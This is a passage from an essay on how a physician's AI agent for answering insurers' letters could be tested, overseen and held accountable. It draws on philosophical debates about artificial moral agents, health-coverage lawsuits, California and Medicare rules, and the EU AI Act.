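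| Gatekeeper | Block a reply that the physician wants to send | Every reply passes through it, it misses few breaches, and it rarely blocks an urgent message |
| Decision-maker | Send the reply | All of the above, plus evidence about the facts it relies on and a way to stop it, trace its errors and appeal |

This evidence includes proofs about the agent's choices as well as its agreement with ethicists, but neither shows that the agent has read the consent form correctly. The hospital has to test the agent's reading on letters.

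Suppose the hospital will accept at most one wrongful disclosure per 1,000 letters. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no errors in n test letters would be 0.999<sup>n</sup>. This falls below 5% at about 3,000 letters, so the hospital needs roughly that many test letters without an error before it can be 95% confident that the agent is within the limit.

An agent that only advises needs fewer error-free test letters than one that decides. If physicians catch nine out of ten wrongful disclosures, the drafts can contain one per 100, and about 300 error-free letters are enough. But the hospital has to measure how many errors physicians catch, for example by mixing faulty drafts in with the good ones, because someone who has approved 200 good drafts in a row may barely read the next. If physicians have only a minute per letter and must justify every change, the agent is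 close to being a decision-maker, even if the hospital calls it an adviser.

### The case against building them

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject the usual reasons for giving machines moral reasoning. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about a moral situation without real-time input from a person. Their main argument is that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a nursing home is in such a situation, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on the program, but the operator makes the decision and is responsible for it.

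They also think most of the harm machines do is a safety problem. Lawn mowers have guards, lifts have door sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. If a machine is too complex to predict, its owners can restrict where it works.

Machine ethicists, including Wiegel, have argued that moral agents would increase public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public should trust. Trusting the algorithm would require opening it to scrutiny, trusting the designers would require a code of conduct, and trusting the development process would require standards and certificates. They also find it inconsistent to argue that machines need moral reasoning because their behavior is unpredictable and then ask people to trust those machines.

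They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but would let academic research continue. Wiegel's experiments could therefore go on, but if the moratorium also covered software, an insurer could not buy the resulting agents.

### When a person can decide in time

Formosa and Ryan reply in *Making Moral Machines* that safety is not always enough. A machine may have to rescue someone, choose between two people's safety, or weigh safety against another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medication. They favour moral agents in these situations only where passing the judgement to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. Their standard example is a self-driving car that has to brake in an emergency. They accept that a toaster needs no moral reasoning and that people should keep many decisions for themselves.

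The physician's case meets the first half of this test because the duties of confidentiality and correction conflict, and no guard or sensor removes the conflict. A hospital that called an agent "safe" because it never discloses anything outside the consent would itself be ranking confidentiality above correction.

The case fails the second half, because the insurer's letter can wait a day for the physician to read it. So the two papers mostly agree here that the agent should draft the reply and a person should decide. But Formosa and Ryan have the better argument when a paramedic requests an unconscious patient's allergies at three in the morning.

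The weak point in their test is the phrase "too inefficient", because the test doesn't specify how much money must be at stake before inefficiency counts. A hospital with ten such letters a week has little reason to automate the decision, but an insurer with a million claims will say that human review is too inefficient for almost all of them.

Restricting the setting also helps more in an office than on a road. Robbins later proposed "envelopment", which means knowing a system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries, much as a dishwasher confines dishwashing to a box. Formosa and Ryan object that cars confined to special zones would save fewer lives. A physician's agent that accepts only a standard form and can send only listed facts loses much less of its usefulness. It would still receive false statements that the form's designers hadn't expected, and should pass them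 to a person.

### Who answers for a wrongful disclosure

Suppose a clerk enters the consent too broadly, and the agent therefore sends the insurer a letter that mentions the concealed illness. A programmer let the agent act on a single entry, the hospital chose to send letters without review, and the physician's name is on the letter, but neither they nor the clerk decided to disclose the illness.

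Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Formosa and Ryan treat it as a practical problem that regulation can solve. For self-driving cars, the law could make owners or manufacturers fully liable, or require every user to pay into an insurance scheme. They compare this to owning a dog, where the owner is responsible for what the dog does without controlling its every movement. They concede that a collective fund may not satisfy people who want a particular person punished.

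The simplest rule for the applicant would make the hospital liable to him and let it recover what it can from its supplier. He shouldn't have to find out whose code was at fault. But compensation is a poorer remedy here than after a car accident, because it pays for the damage without restoring secrecy, and the underwriter will still have read the letter even if a court orders the insurer to delete it.

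The chance to contest a disclosure is therefore most useful before the agent sends the letter. The agent could show the applicant the facts it would send and the part of the consent form it relies on. It could then give him a few days to raise objections with a person who can stop the letter, because an appeal to the same program with the same facts would be useless.

It is harder to contest the agent's decision when it wrongly withholds information. If the agent withholds a fact that the consent covers, the insurer may never learn that there was anything to ask about. The hospital would have to review a sample of the agent's refusals itself, since nobody outside the hospital would know enough to complain.

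Both kinds of review need records. Fisher, List and colleagues report in *Engineering Moral Machines* that participants in a 2016 seminar wanted some systems, such as driverless cars, to have "ethical black boxes" that record the machine's moral decisions for later investigation. The physician's agent would have to record the version of the consent form, the facts it used, the rule it applied and who approved the letter. That log would include the concealed illness, so it needs the same access limits as the medical record.

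Wiegel left moral responsibility out of his thesis because he built his agents mainly for experiments. He suggests that people might be more willing to delegate responsibility to agents that act rightly and can justify what they do. A justification would help the applicant contest a letter, but it wouldn't give him anyone to hold to account.

### Whether rules can hold all of it

A deeper objection is that nobody can write moral judgement down completely as rules. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that no complete formalisation of common-sense morality exists, and that its principles are often vague, depend on context and conflict with each other. A stronger version of the objection is that no complete formalisation will ever exist. A rule against betraying a patient's trust works only if someone recognises a betrayal. A further rule could define betrayal, but someone would still have to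 recognise which cases fit it.

Formosa and Ryan reply that people can't spell out how to play the board game Go expertly either, yet programs learned to do it. That answers the claim that machines can't acquire the skill, but a program that learns this way lacks the explicit rules that made the Delft agents open to inspection. A program can also learn Go from who wins, while the physician's case has no agreed result to learn from, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins say of moral decisions in general.

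Wiegel assumes in his thesis that modal logic can express all morality, though he admits that some moral propositions may be beyond his tools. He replied that ethicists have not yet described the subtleties of white lies and justified secrecy precisely enough. He also defended, with the thesis, the proposition that the harder a moral epistemology (an account of how people know what is right) is to implement, the more likely it is to be fruitless.

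That rule is a bad one for a hospital, whose duties to patients remain even when they are difficult to program, though it may be sensible for choosing research projects. Any failure can also be answered with "not yet", so that reply doesn't help anyone decide what to install this year. Until someone has expressed the missing part, the hospital has to leave it to a person, and the agent has to recognise when it has reached that part.

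Wiegel's other reply, that stricter rules may do less harm overall, can at least be tested. A hospital could take its old correspondence, work out what a strict rule would have done, and ask outside reviewers to count the harms under the rule and in what actually happened. The reviewers would have to look beyond the totals, because clerks make different mistakes from one another, while a program repeats the same mistake for every applicant of the same kind. A repeated mistake is easier to find and repair, but it can affect far more people before anybody notices.

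### Automated decisions on health coverage

US health insurers already use software to help decide which care they will pay for. Nobody has shown that the systems described here reason about norms, so readers can learn from them what courts and regulators demand, but not whether agents with explicit duties work.

In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in a federal court in Minnesota in 2023, the plaintiffs allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict in place of physicians' judgement and cut off payment for care that patients needed after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The plaintiffs base the contract claim on plan documents stating that clinical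 staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the judge did not decide whether they had.

The dispute is therefore about how much authority the program has. An insurer that says its program only advises needs records of what the staff did with the advice, including how often they did not follow it.

California's legislature dealt with the same question by statute. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers software that health plans and insurers use to review whether care is medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely only on group data. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The state must also be able to inspect the software.

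Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is trying out such software. Its WISeR model (for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use artificial intelligence to help review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. A licensed clinician must make any decision that a request doesn't meet the criteria, but this limits the effect of that incentive only if the clinician has time to disagree.

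California and Medicare both require a human to check refusals, because a wrongful refusal hurts the patient while a wrongful approval mostly costs money. The physician's agent needs a human to check releases instead, because there is usually time to correct a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful disclosure. The hospital might therefore let the agent decline a request by itself but require a physician to approve any release. The emergency request for allergies would need an exception.

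### Life and health insurance under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in health insurance or life insurance, which is Wiegel's own example. Developers of these systems must manage risks, provide for automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. An insurer must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the system significantly affects them.

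Insurers have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of uses, which includes insurance, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

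A software underwriter that assessed the applicant's health risk would probably fall under the AI Act's insurance heading. The attending physician's agent probably would not, because it answers letters and doesn't set premiums. It could therefore face fewer requirements under the Act than the underwriter, even though it has the harder conflict of duties. Medical confidentiality and data-protection law would still apply to it.

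### When a law, a role or a data flow changes

Evidence about an agent goes out of date when its surroundings change. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a vaccination programme. A patient registered at a clinic in one country wants to be vaccinated in another, where he lives. Checking his request may mean combining several policies and resolving inconsistencies between them, and the eligibility rules can change whenever a new variant appears. The vaccination centre's program can then start giving wrong answers even though nobody at the centre has changed it.

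For the physician's agent, different changes call for different checks:

| Change | Invented example | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute allows physicians to report drivers with epilepsy | The new formula, every rule that refers to the amended clause, and the whole set for contradictions |
| Role | The insurer merges underwriting with sales | The combined rights of the new role, any delegated rights, and which groups may share data |
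| Data flow | The hospital's bills begin to name treatments | Every filter on disclosure, and every route by which the insurer could infer a diagnosis |
| Language model | The supplier installs a new version | The test letters, because the old results describe the old version |

The merged role is easy to get wrong. If a programmer adds the two rows of the role-rights matrix together, sales staff gain the underwriter's right to use medical data. No formula has changed and the rules may still be consistent, but the applicant never agreed to this use.

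The hospital also has to decide how to handle consent given under earlier rules and roles. If an applicant signs a consent form in March and the insurer reorganises in June, the hospital must determine whether his consent covers the new recipient. The cautious approach is to apply whichever version of the rules is stricter until he signs again. The hospital can do this only if it has dated every rule and kept the earlier versions.

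The hospital can't see the insurer's staff list, so it also depends on others to report changes. It could require the insurer to name the recipient's role in every letter and have the agent stop when it doesn't recognize the role. While staff check a change, the hospital can limit the agent to giving advice and have physicians send the letters themselves.
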